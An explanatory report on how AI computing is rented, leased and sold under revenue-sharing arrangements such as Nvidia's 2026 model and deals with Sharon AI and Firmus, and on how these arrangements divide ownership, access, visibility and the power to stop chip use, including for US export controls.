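# Renting, leasing and revenue-sharing in AI chip sales, and what they mean for the governance of computing power

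## What is sold when AI computing is sold as a service?

A company that sells AI computing as a service sells time on AI chips, or work done on them, rather than the chips themselves. The customer pays by the hour, by the month or by the job, and the machines usually stay in a data center that another company runs. AI developers need these chips in very large numbers to train models (build them from data) and then run them for users. The United States restricts where the most powerful chips may go. A customer who rents a chip gets only part of the full control that a buyer would have, and the contract and the technical set-up determine who keeps the rest.

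### From the chip to the user

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which companies such as Nvidia and AMD design. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger units built from these chips. A server is a single computer that holds several accelerators, some general-purpose processors, storage and networking. A cluster is a group of linked servers that can work together on one job, and a data center is the building that powers, cools and connects the clusters. In 2024 the most advanced models needed clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators.

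Several companies stand between the designer of a chip and the AI developer whose model runs on it. The designer often sells through a server maker, which builds the chips into machines and resells them. An owner buys the machines, sometimes only to lease them out. A data-center operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A compute provider operates the chips and sells access to them. It may be a large general-purpose cloud, which the industry calls a hyperscaler, or a neocloud, which specialises in renting out AI chips. The AI developer buys this access and serves its own customers. *GPUaaS*, a briefing on the rental market by the law firm A&O Shearman, also includes importers, because someone has to obtain the licences to move chips across borders.

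One company can fill several of these roles, or several companies can share one site. Four companies share the data center in Abilene, Texas, the flagship of OpenAI's Stargate project. Under the plan described by The Decoder, Crusoe operates the facility, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital finance it, Oracle leases it, and OpenAI uses the computing power. The design has eight buildings with room for up to 50,000 Nvidia chips each. Oracle, rather than OpenAI, committed about $40 billion for the chips, according to TechSpot, while Crusoe and Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity for construction.

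AI chips are commonly owned by one company and used by another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks who owns the world's AI chips, warns in *AI Chip Owners* that ownership is a poor guide to use, because most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they train and run them on. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI reportedly rents most of the computing power it uses on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI adds that even the hyperscalers, the biggest owners, do not own all the chips they use.

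### Why customers rent, and what they get

One obvious reason to rent AI chips is cost. ITPro's *GPU-as-a-service* reports that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022, rents for between $2 and $10 an hour and costs tens of thousands of dollars to buy. At $2 an hour, renting one continuously costs about $17,500 a year. An ordinary company also has nowhere to put the newest machines. One technology executive told ITPro that corporate data centers supply 10 to 20 kilowatts to each rack of servers, while Nvidia's recent hardware can draw 150 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

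For the largest users, the difficulty is raising the money. Seetharaman and Wang report that a new data center of the size OpenAI wants costs roughly $50 billion, of which only about $15 billion goes to land, buildings and standard equipment. Chips account for much of the rest, and lenders find them harder to finance than buildings because nobody is sure how long a chip will keep its value. Leases and other ways of paying over time address this problem.

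Selling hardware as a service is older than the AI boom. Rogers (2022), in *New server leasing models promise cloud-like flexibility*, describes how server makers such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell moved from selling machines to selling subscriptions. In this hardware-as-a-service model, the vendor delivers a server to the customer's own data center but continues to own it, even after the term ends. The vendor installs 10% to 20% more capacity than the customer asked for, maintains the machine, and tracks usage through a software portal. The customer commits to a monthly minimum and pays extra for any usage above it. Cloud rental differs in that the machine stays with the provider.

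Cloud rental varies in how much the provider manages. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing hardware over a network and chooses its own software. The provider usually divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and keeps a thin layer of its own software to manage them. In bare-metal rental, the provider leaves out that layer, and the customer gets a whole physical server and runs everything on it, including the operating system. In a managed cloud, the provider looks after more of the software, and the customer brings its applications and data. In training-as-a-service, the provider uses its own chips to run the customer's training job. A customer may also pay for a finished model's replies to its questions, without dealing with hardware at all.

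Each of these grades can be sold under different price plans. ITPro distinguishes on-demand rental, which carries no commitment; reserved capacity, which is cheaper but commits the customer for a fixed period; and spot rental, which offers spare capacity at a discount of up to 70%. Spot customers agree that the provider may take the capacity back without notice, which can stop their work.

### Five powers over a chip

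It helps to take control of a chip apart into five powers, because the arrangements above hand them to different people.

- **Legal title** is ownership: the right to sell the chip, to pledge it as security for a loan, and to have it back when a lease ends.
- **Physical possession** means having the chip in one's own building, where one can unplug it or carry it away.
- **Administrator access** is command of the software on the machine, enough to install an operating system, admit users or turn off a monitoring program.
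- **Sight of use** ranges from the crude (how many hours, how much electricity) to the intimate (the customer's code and data).
- **The ability to stop use** is the power to cut off whoever is using the chip, by closing an account, blocking the network or switching off the power.

The last of these makes chips attractive to people who want to govern AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that because hardware is physical, its holder can exclude others from it, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms and trained models. An outright sale transfers that power permanently to the buyer, while a rental leaves it with the provider, who can use it at any time during the contract.

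The usual position under each arrangement is as follows. "Host" means a separate data-center operator, if there is one, and "provider" means the compute provider.

| Arrangement | Legal title | Physical possession | Administrator access | Sight of use | Ability to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Buyer | Buyer or its host | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Sale with a software subscription | Buyer owns the chips and licenses the software | Buyer or its host | Buyer | Buyer; also the software maker if the software reports back | Buyer; the software maker can end the licence for its software |
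| Lease from a finance vehicle | Finance vehicle | Lessee or its host | Lessee | Lessee; the finance vehicle gets the reports its contract provides for | Lessee; the finance vehicle after a default |
| Revenue-sharing sale | Cloud that buys the chips | That cloud or its host | That cloud, shared with its customers | That cloud; the chip maker needs at least revenue figures | That cloud |
| Bare-metal rental | Provider or its lessor | Provider or its host | Customer on the server; provider on the network | Customer in full; provider from outside | Provider |
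| Managed cloud | Provider or its lessor | Provider or its host | Provider for the lower layers; customer for its own applications | Customer; provider in more detail than on bare metal | Provider |
| Training-as-a-service | Provider or its lessor | Provider or its host | Provider | Provider, which runs the job; customer sees its results | Provider |
| Access to a finished model | Model company, or the provider it rents from | Model company, provider or host | Model company, or shared with its provider | Model company sees requests and replies | Model company; its provider can cut off the whole service |

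A contract can change any of these cells. A finance vehicle, which is a company that exists to hold assets and borrow against them, owns the leased chips but has no machine room or staff to run them, so ownership gives it little say over their daily use. Its interest is in being paid. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes lenders in this market whose contracts include live monitoring of service levels and the right to end a deal when performance slips. This monitoring shows whether the customer is getting the service it pays for, but it need not reveal what the customer computes.

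The revenue-sharing row is the easiest to misread, because a share of revenue gives the chip seller a reason to care how busy a chip is but does not give it access to the chip. In the model that Nvidia introduced in July 2026, Nvidia earns the normal price of its hardware plus a share of the cloud revenue the hardware brings in, and it lends its credit to the venture. The cloud companies procure the machines and sell the service, and by DIGIT's account they also operate the machines.

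Rentals differ most in who has administrator access. Heim and colleagues explain that in a bare-metal rental, the customer is responsible for all the software while the provider keeps control of the network. The provider can count hours and measure power draw, but it has difficulty collecting readings from inside the chip, such as how hard the processing cores are working. It can still end the rental.

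### Three companies called "the vendor"

Discussions of chips and control often turn on what "the vendor" can do, and the word covers three different businesses.

After an outright sale, the chip maker has none of the five powers, although software it supplies may restore some of them. Its influence over customers comes mainly from their need for future chips. A&O Shearman describes Nvidia's framework for cloud partners, under which the partners deploy chips in approved environments and receive priority when supplies are short. A cloud provider that depends on next year's chips has good reason to keep Nvidia satisfied, but this commercial pressure works slowly and affects the provider as a whole, so Nvidia cannot use it to stop one user's training run at short notice.

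The chips' legal owner may be a company set up by a bank, an asset financier or the cloud provider itself. Its remedy is to repossess them, usually after a missed payment.

The operator, or compute provider, runs the machines from day to day and usually has the power to observe and stop their use. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible and say that providers already do it widely. At Abilene, under the plan described above, Oracle would be the company able to revoke OpenAI's access. Crusoe could presumably cut the electricity, but that would stop everything in the building. The sale of the chips would not give Nvidia either power.

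Google is the main exception. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it holds around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its stock consists of TPUs. Google designs, owns and operates these chips, and when it uses them for its own Gemini models it is also the developer, so it holds all five powers. This does not necessarily give outsiders better oversight. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider that is also the developer may have an incentive in effect to collude with itself, and that the independent check weakens. A chip maker can also rent back chips it has sold. Clifford Chance cites the neocloud Lambda, which buys chips from Nvidia, one of its investors, and then rents capacity on them to Nvidia. In that deal Lambda is the vendor and can cut off Nvidia's access.

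### Export controls and the measure of a chip

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to certain places or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS (2023) said its chip rules were meant to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military.

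The rules apply to companies as well as to territory. A company counts as a restricted-country company if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in a country in BIS's Country Group D:5, which lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Sales that require a licence may still be approved. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The rules also cover software, which matters to anyone who sells chips with a subscription attached. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, BIS's December 2024 package treats a commercial software licence key as a new export of the software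 it unlocks.

BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Including bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips.

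Until November 2026, these controls restricted chip shipments to China and Macau and to companies headquartered there, but the same companies could rent time on chips in third countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A BIS rule that month covered rented capacity as well. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives its threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance) of remote computing for restricted-country companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip. By comparison, a single building at Abilene has room for 50,000 newer, more powerful chips.

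## How do revenue-sharing and leasing deals for AI chips work?

A cloud company has to pay for chips before it earns anything from them, and young companies usually have to borrow the money. According to Nvidia, even long-term commitments from customers have not been enough to persuade lenders. Revenue-sharing and leasing are two ways around this problem. In a revenue-sharing deal, the cloud company still buys the chips, and Nvidia supports the company's credit in return for part of its income. In a lease, a finance company buys the chips and rents them to the user.

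### Nvidia's model of July 2026

Under the revenue-sharing model, Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company at its normal price. It also promises to cover certain payments if things go wrong, so that banks will finance the project. The cloud company then sells time on the machines to start-ups, model builders, research organisations and other businesses. Nvidia receives part of what these customers pay for the capacity it has supported.

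Nvidia's announcement describes a sale followed by a share of revenue, which matters for control because a cloud company that has bought its chips owns them. Some press reports gave the impression that the share replaces the purchase price. The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026) opens by saying that clouds will give up a share of revenue rather than pay the full cost upfront, although it later says that Nvidia also collects its standard product revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue*, citing Bloomberg, describes developers who receive credits for tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in exchange for a share of future sales. Nvidia's announcement does not mention these credits.

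The credit support can take several forms. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that the company guarantees some cloud partners' data-center leases, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion (Peddie, *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*). These guarantees cover the land, the power and the building shell. Nvidia can also promise a cloud company a minimum income from the chips, as it did in the first deal under the model.

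According to Kress, Nvidia receives the revenue share only "where certain criteria are met", and only on revenue from third-party customers. She does not name the criteria in the remarks that Peddie quotes. The limit to third-party customers suggests that a cloud company would owe no revenue share on chips it kept for its own research.

### The first partners, Sharon AI and Firmus

Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud listed on Nasdaq, announced its deal in June 2026, a few weeks before Nvidia presented the model publicly. Its press release describes a six-year agreement covering 72 megawatts of new data-center capacity in Australia and up to 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

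Sharon AI's chief executive, James Manning, explained the payments on the company's August earnings call (Sharon AI 2026). Nvidia guarantees Sharon AI at least $4.9 billion in revenue over the six years, or about $817 million a year. For 40,000 chips running day and night, this comes to about $2.33 per chip per hour. Sharon AI keeps all the revenue up to that level and shares anything above it with Nvidia.

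Nvidia's announcement refers more broadly to a share of the cloud revenue on the supported capacity. Applying a percentage to Sharon AI's total sales would therefore overstate what Nvidia earns from this deal. The floor is mainly for lenders, who can count on the guaranteed revenue when deciding how much to lend. They are in effect relying on Nvidia's ability to pay as well as Sharon AI's.

Manning expects to beat the floor comfortably. A few days before the call, Sharon AI signed a five-year contract at more than $4 per chip-hour, its highest price so far, for B300 chips, which are from the same generation as the GB300. It plans to install the Nvidia-backed chips in the first half of 2027 and to be billing for all of them by the third quarter. Most will go to model builders and companies that run models for others, on three-to-five-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay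 for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it.

Sharon AI treats Nvidia in some respects as a customer. According to IT Brief Australia, the company counts the $4.9 billion towards its $8.8 billion of signed contracts, which it defines as committed customer spending. On the call, Manning also spoke of reselling the Nvidia capacity. If nobody else rents the chips, Nvidia has to pay up to the floor, but Manning did not say whether Nvidia could then use the idle chips itself. If it could, it would have a tenant's powers over them as well as a supplier's influence.

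Firmus Technologies, the other early partner, is planning a much larger campus in Batam, Indonesia, which should grow to 360 megawatts and up to 170,000 Nvidia chips. The chips will have to comply with US export rules. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Firmus expects customers to commit to $25 billion to $30 billion of purchases over the first six years. That would be roughly $2.80 to $3.40 per chip-hour if all 170,000 chips ran for the full six years. The real figure per working chip would be higher, since the campus will fill up in stages. The article does not say how much of the money, if any, Nvidia guarantees.

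### Terms that are not public

The published terms give the Sharon AI deal's size and length but omit most of what would show how much influence Nvidia has. Sharon AI reported the deal to the US securities regulator on 12 June. According to Tom's Hardware, the filing gave the six-year term, 72 megawatts and number of chips, but neither Nvidia nor its partners have disclosed the percentage they agreed on.

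Listed companies often have to file their important contracts as exhibits. In early August 2026, BamSEC's *SharonAI Holdings Inc*, a list of the contracts Sharon AI has filed, included employment agreements, share purchase agreements and a redacted services agreement, but identified none of them as the Nvidia agreement. An outsider relying on those filings could not learn what percentage Nvidia takes, whether Nvidia may audit Sharon AI's books, what usage figures Sharon AI must report, or whether the deal limits the customers Sharon AI may serve. The Next Web notes that Nvidia has also not said whether later partners will get the same terms.

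Limits on customers are especially important for governance, because a clause that barred certain customers, or required Nvidia's consent to large ones, would give Nvidia a say in who uses the chips. Public information about the deal does not show whether it contains such a clause.

### A worked example

Suppose that a cloud company owns 1,000 chips, rents them out 80% of the time and charges $6 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so its annual revenue is:

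1,000 × 8,760 × 0.80 × $6 = about $42.0 million

If Nvidia took an illustrative 10% of this revenue, it would receive about $4.2 million a year on top of the price of the chips. The $6 hourly price is plausible for recent hardware, since Nvidia cites cloud rates of about $5.30 to $7.05 an hour for its B200 chips. Customers who commit for years pay less. At the rate in Sharon AI's recent contract, about $4 an hour, the same 1,000 chips would earn about $28.0 million a year.

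A guaranteed floor changes the result considerably. Sharon AI's floor works out at about $20.4 million a year for every 1,000 chips. The table compares a 10% share of all revenue with a 10% share of revenue above that floor, assuming the two companies add up the revenue from all the chips once a year.

| Chips rented and hourly price | Cloud revenue | Nvidia's income from 10% of all revenue | Nvidia's income from 10% above the floor |
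|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at $6 | $42.0 million | $4.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 60% at $4 | $21.0 million | $2.1 million | $0.06 million |
| 40% at $3 | $10.5 million | $1.1 million | Nvidia pays $9.9 million |

With a floor, Nvidia earns less in a good year and has to pay in a bad one. In this example, one bad year costs it more than four times what it earns in a good year. A higher percentage would narrow that gap, but the guarantee makes most sense as a way to sell chips to a company that could not otherwise have financed them, with the recurring income as a smaller benefit.

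### What Nvidia needs to know to collect its share

To calculate its share, Nvidia needs to know which chips the deal covers and what customers paid for them. Sharon AI expects to have more than 64,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2027, and at most 40,000 of these are covered by the revenue-sharing deal, so the chips in the deal must be accounted for separately. Bundled services make the share harder to calculate. A recent Sharon AI customer ordered 10 petabytes of storage for every 1,000 chips, while the standard design has three. If a contract under the Nvidia deal included that much storage, the two companies would have to agree how much of the bill counted as chip revenue.

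None of these calculations requires measurements from inside a chip. Manning pointed out that a take-or-pay customer owes the same amount whether it uses the machines 100% of the time or 40%. An accountant could therefore work out Nvidia's share from contracts and invoices. Nvidia might learn that a start-up had reserved 5,000 chips for three years without learning whether the start-up ever switched them on. For on-demand rental, the accountant would also need the number of hours sold, which the cloud's billing system already records.

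A right to usage figures is much weaker than a right to direct the use of the chips. With the figures, Nvidia could check that it was receiving the correct amount and see how busy each cloud was. If the reports named customers, it could also see who was renting. Inspecting a customer's work would require access to the machines or to the network around them. Stopping that work would require control of the cloud's systems, or a contract that obliged the cloud provider to follow Nvidia's instructions.

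Tom's Hardware reports that Sharon AI has a second revenue-sharing arrangement, in which an investor called Digital Alpha has provided a facility of up to $200 million in return for part of the company's revenue. This gives Digital Alpha a claim on Sharon AI's cash, but there is no reason to think it lets the investor see or stop what runs on the servers. A revenue share gives Nvidia the same kind of claim.

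Nvidia still has more influence than an ordinary investor, because Sharon AI, like other cloud partners, depends on it for future chips. Manning hopes good results with the first 40,000 will lead to a larger programme. He also said Nvidia's share of revenue gives it a reason to help find customers who pay higher rates. That share might also make Nvidia less willing to see a paying customer turned away.

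### Deals that came before

Nvidia had already supported its customers' finances in 2025. In a $6.3 billion deal, it agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, could not sell to others. Sharon AI's floor protects lenders in much the same way, but its deal also includes a revenue share, so Nvidia gains when the capacity sells well.

Nvidia's $1.5 billion agreement to rent back chips it had sold to the neocloud Lambda made it Lambda's largest customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability*. Kress says that Nvidia's cloud agreements support the design of its chips and the development of its own AI models. These commitments had reached $29 billion by July 2026, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier, according to Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings*.

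xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a structure closer to the leases of 2026. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported, on the word of unnamed insiders, that xAI was raising $20 billion to pay for chips. About $12 billion of this was debt, which xAI planned to channel through a finance vehicle created for the deal. The vehicle would buy the chips from Nvidia and lease them to xAI for its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, while Nvidia would invest $2 billion in equity. xAI would thus have the use of the chips without owning them, and the lenders would have a claim on hardware that could be leased to someone else if xAI stopped paying.

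### The $500 billion leasing platforms

On 10 August 2026, Nvidia announced that six financial firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) would set up platforms to repeat this kind of arrangement on a large scale. Nvidia says the platforms should raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. That sum is a target for all the platforms together, and investors have not committed it to any single fund or customer.

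*AI chip financing*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes how such a lease works. A finance vehicle borrows money, buys chips from Nvidia and keeps legal title to them. The user pays rent, which the vehicle uses to repay its lenders, typically over three to five years. Pinsent Masons expects the vehicles to divide their debt into layers called tranches. Investors in the junior tranche receive a higher return than senior investors because they take losses first.

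Suppose the chips in one of these leases cost $1 billion and the rent repays $700 million of that over the term. The vehicle then has to recover the remaining $300 million by selling the chips or leasing them again. This $300 million is the residual value, which is what the chips are expected to be worth when the lease ends. The investors can lose money if the user stops paying rent, or if the user pays in full but the chips are worth less than $300 million. Nvidia's residual-value support addresses only the risk that the chips are worth less than expected.

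The two published accounts of this support differ. Pinsent Masons writes that Nvidia has guaranteed that leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease. Nvidia says it may, in some cases, provide support "for up to 25% of an opportunity", and will decide project by project. Under the law firm's version, Nvidia would have to pay if the value of $1 billion of chips fell below $250 million. In its own account, Nvidia caps its support but does not say how far the value must fall before it pays anything.

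The difference could be large. If the chips in the example sold for $200 million, Nvidia would pay the vehicle $50 million under a guarantee that they would keep 25% of their value, or $100 million under a promise to cover the shortfall against the expected $300 million. Without any support from Nvidia, the investors would bear the whole $100 million shortfall.

Nvidia's version is more reliable because it comes from the company that would have to pay, and it describes support as optional. An individual contract could still take the form that Pinsent Masons describes, because a 25% floor would also cap Nvidia's loss at 25% of the chips' price. However, Nvidia does not define an "opportunity". If the word covers a whole data-center project, including the building and power supply, the limit could exceed 25% of the chips' price.

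Who bears the first loss therefore depends on the deal. Without Nvidia's support, the junior investors do. With it, Nvidia may pay from the first dollar of the shortfall or only after the investors have lost a certain amount, depending on the contract. A company that leases the chips should not expect this support to protect it. Pinsent Masons points out that the promise is between Nvidia and the financiers, so the company has no direct claim under it.

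Nvidia is willing to offer support because it thinks chips hold their value longer than lenders have assumed. It notes that customers still rent the A100, which it introduced in 2020, and that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. Pinsent Masons replies that these prices come from a period of exceptionally strong demand. More efficient AI models could reduce the need for older chips, as could competitors to CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI programs depend on. Nvidia also affects the value of old chips by releasing better ones almost every year.

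Leasing does little to change Nvidia's control over supply. The same factories make the chips whether customers lease or buy them, so a company offered a lease may still have to wait for hardware, and Nvidia still decides who receives scarce chips first.

### Who answers for export rules under a lease?

A lease separates the company that owns the chips from the company that uses them, which can make it unclear who is responsible for export compliance. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises the parties to settle several open questions in the lease: who must keep checking that the chips are used lawfully, who should provide the end-user certificate (a statement of who will use the goods and for what purpose), and how to treat chips that go to a new user after the lease ends.

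A change of user is particularly difficult to handle under export controls. Suppose a company leasing 5,000 chips in a data center outside the United States goes bankrupt, and the finance vehicle finds a new user. Because the EAR also cover transfers within a foreign country, the change could still need a license even if the chips never leave the building. The vehicle would have to investigate the new user, although it may have little experience of export law. Such changes could become common, since Nvidia's case that its chips hold their value depends on another customer, cloud or operator being able to take them over easily.

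The lease can determine who carries out the checks and who pays if they fail, but it cannot bind BIS, which is not a party to it. A lessor that leaves all the checks to the user therefore takes a risk, especially if the user has disappeared by the time a problem is found. A revenue-sharing deal raises fewer of these questions because the cloud company owns and operates the chips.

### The charge of circular financing

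Critics say Nvidia is helping to pay for its own sales. In circular financing, a supplier gives money or credit to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products, making the supplier's sales look stronger than they would have been without its help. Tom's Hardware asked in 2025 whether customers were buying Nvidia's chips because they needed them or because Nvidia was helping to pay for them. Peddie says the 2026 deals raise the same concern.

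In the first half of its 2027 financial year, which ended in July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares and other equity, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). That total is not limited to investments in customers. The amount that customers owed Nvidia also rose, from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July. This increase is weaker evidence for the charge, because Nvidia's sales had roughly doubled in a year and unpaid bills normally grow with sales.

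The largest guarantee concerns a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to support OpenAI's 20-year leases there with guarantees of up to $105 billion. The guarantees will take effect in stages and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. With limited exceptions, the campus may contain only Nvidia's hardware. Kress estimated that each generation of chips installed there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. Nvidia is taking a large risk to secure a customer that will find it hard to switch suppliers at that site.

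Nvidia replies that the leasing platforms bring in independent money. The financial firms will examine each project's customer, demand, cash flow and residual value, and they can refuse to invest. Nvidia also argues that demand is real and comes from many kinds of customer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that the risk was low because other customers could use the same infrastructure, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia’s Q2 FY27 revenue rose 106% year-on-year to $96.2 billion*.

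This reply is most convincing for leases that Nvidia does not support, because the investors risk their own money and so have good reason to check the project carefully. It is less convincing when Nvidia covers part of the residual value, because the investors are assessing a safer investment than the chips alone. It does not really answer the criticism of the Sharon AI deal, in which lenders can rely on a minimum revenue that Nvidia has promised.

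Huang's argument about reuse also depends on why a customer fails. If one cloud company goes bankrupt while others are waiting for chips, a new user should be easy to find. If demand for AI computing falls across the market, many customers could fail at once, just as rents and resale prices are dropping. Nvidia would then have to pay out on its guarantees while selling fewer new chips and receiving less from its revenue shares.

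## What control does a provider keep when it rents out chips or trains models for customers?

A compute provider can give customers control of nearly the whole machine or almost none of it. Following one job through the main kinds of service shows how much control the provider keeps in each.

### One training job, four kinds of service

Suppose a hospital group wants to fine-tune an open-weight AI model, one that anyone may download, by training it further on the group's own patient letters. The job needs 64 H100 chips for two weeks, or 21,504 chip-hours. At $2.64 per chip-hour, the H100 rate that the consulting firm BCG gives for April 2026, it costs about $57,000.

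The product is a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in about 20 minutes. If the provider gives the hospital access to the file, the hospital could copy everything it paid for onto a portable drive.

**Bare metal.** The provider keeps control of the firmware, the built-in software that starts each component before the operating system loads. It usually also keeps control of a small management processor on each server, which lets it restart the machine or switch it off remotely. The hospital does the rest. It installs the operating system, schedules the jobs, loads the letters and saves the weights wherever it likes. When the contract ends, it copies its files out. A careful provider then wipes the disks and checks the firmware,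 which a customer with full control of the server may have altered.

**Virtual machines.** The hospital still chooses an operating system and runs its own jobs, but inside a virtual machine that the provider's software creates. The provider decides which physical server hosts it and can pause, copy or delete it from outside. A copy of a running virtual machine can include the contents of its memory, so the provider could technically read the letters and the half-trained weights even if the contract forbids it. Encryption built into the hardware can prevent much of this access. Google's 8tx, a new version of its TPU chip for government agencies and regulated industries, includes such encryption, according to RTTNews' *Google Unveils Two New AI Chips To Challenge Nvidia* (2026).

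**A managed cluster.** Here the provider also runs the operating system and the scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. The hospital submits its training program and data to the queue. The provider's staff hold administrator accounts, which can give them broad access. Under Nvidia's terms for joint trials of DGX Cloud, its cloud service, Nvidia and the customer share the administrator role, and Nvidia monitors jobs, uploaded data and logs for support, security and product improvement. Those terms cover a trial in a shared environment, and a paying hospital would presumably insist on stricter ones.

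With **training-as-a-service**, the hospital uploads the letters in a set format, picks a model and a few settings, and hears from the provider when the job is done. It never logs in to a server. Afterward, it may receive the weights, or only permission to send questions to the finished model.

The table gives the usual division of control.

| | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed cluster | Training-as-a-service |
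|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Customer, inside the virtual machine | Provider | Provider |
| Job scheduling | Customer | Customer; provider picks the physical server | Provider; customer orders its own jobs | Provider |
| Training data | Customer | Customer; provider could copy it unless encryption prevents this | Customer; provider's administrators may have access | Provider holds a copy for the job |
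| Finished weights | Customer | Customer | Customer, on the provider's storage | Provider, unless the service allows downloads |
| What the customer keeps afterwards | Data, code and weights | Data, code and weights | Data, code and weights; job scripts may need rewriting | Its original data; the weights if it could download them |

Contracts can change this. A&O Shearman lists early termination fees and customer step-in rights among the terms that customers and providers negotiate. A step-in right lets the customer take over running the service in agreed circumstances, typically when the provider has failed to run it properly. A customer that used this right would gain powers the operator normally holds.

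Under all four arrangements, the customer has no chips to sell when the project ends. It also has trouble passing on reserved hours that it does not need. BCG notes that the customer can do little with them except sell them back to the provider.

### What a training service lets the customer take away

Training services differ most in whether the customer can download the result, which depends largely on the base model the customer starts from. Many services leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters its behaviour. An adapter is useless without its base model. The customer can run the two together on any suitable machine if the base model is open, but the provider will not hand over a base model that is a trade secret.

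In 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service was of the closed kind. Customers uploaded examples and received the name of a custom model, which they could query through OpenAI's interface. They could not download the weights, and they would lose the model if OpenAI closed their account or retired the base model. Google's tuning service for its Gemini models worked in much the same way.

Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives the customer much more control. The customer writes the training procedure on its own computer and sends the steps to Thinking Machines, which carries them out on a cluster it manages. The base models are open-weight, and the customer can download the adapter it has trained. Thinking Machines therefore runs the whole cluster during training but has no control over the model afterwards. Thinking Machines also depends on other companies'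 hardware. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, named it as a TPU customer on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

Cerebras, a US company that makes AI chips, sells both model training and inference, which means running a finished model. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes its Training Cloud and Inference Cloud as access to AI infrastructure that Cerebras hosts. According to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, customers can rent computing by the month or year or pay by the token. Customers who pay by the token receive only the model's output. The weights of a model trained on Cerebras machines can leave the company's systems. In 2023, for example, the Emirati technology group G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on Cerebras machines and then published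 the weights. G42 was a close partner, however, and a smaller customer would need to check its own contract.

The right to download also limits what the provider can do about misuse. The provider can refuse a training job or stop one halfway, but it cannot recall a file the customer has already copied.

### Which chip makers rent and which sell

Google used to offer its TPUs to customers through its own cloud. In April 2026, Pichai announced that Google would begin delivering them to a select group of customers for use in their own data centers. He said that financial trading firms and some leading AI developers had wanted this, and that the extra volume gave Google economies of scale. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that the first systems shipped in the second quarter (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, 2026).

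By October, Google was also placing TPUs with other compute providers. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, names Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI, and IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* mentions a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is among the direct buyers.

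A company that buys TPUs for its own data centre owns and physically holds the chips, unlike Google's cloud customers. Google still supplies the system software and compilers (the programs that translate a customer's code into instructions for the chip), and its influence after the sale will depend partly on the software licence. Google also chooses who may buy TPUs while they are scarce.

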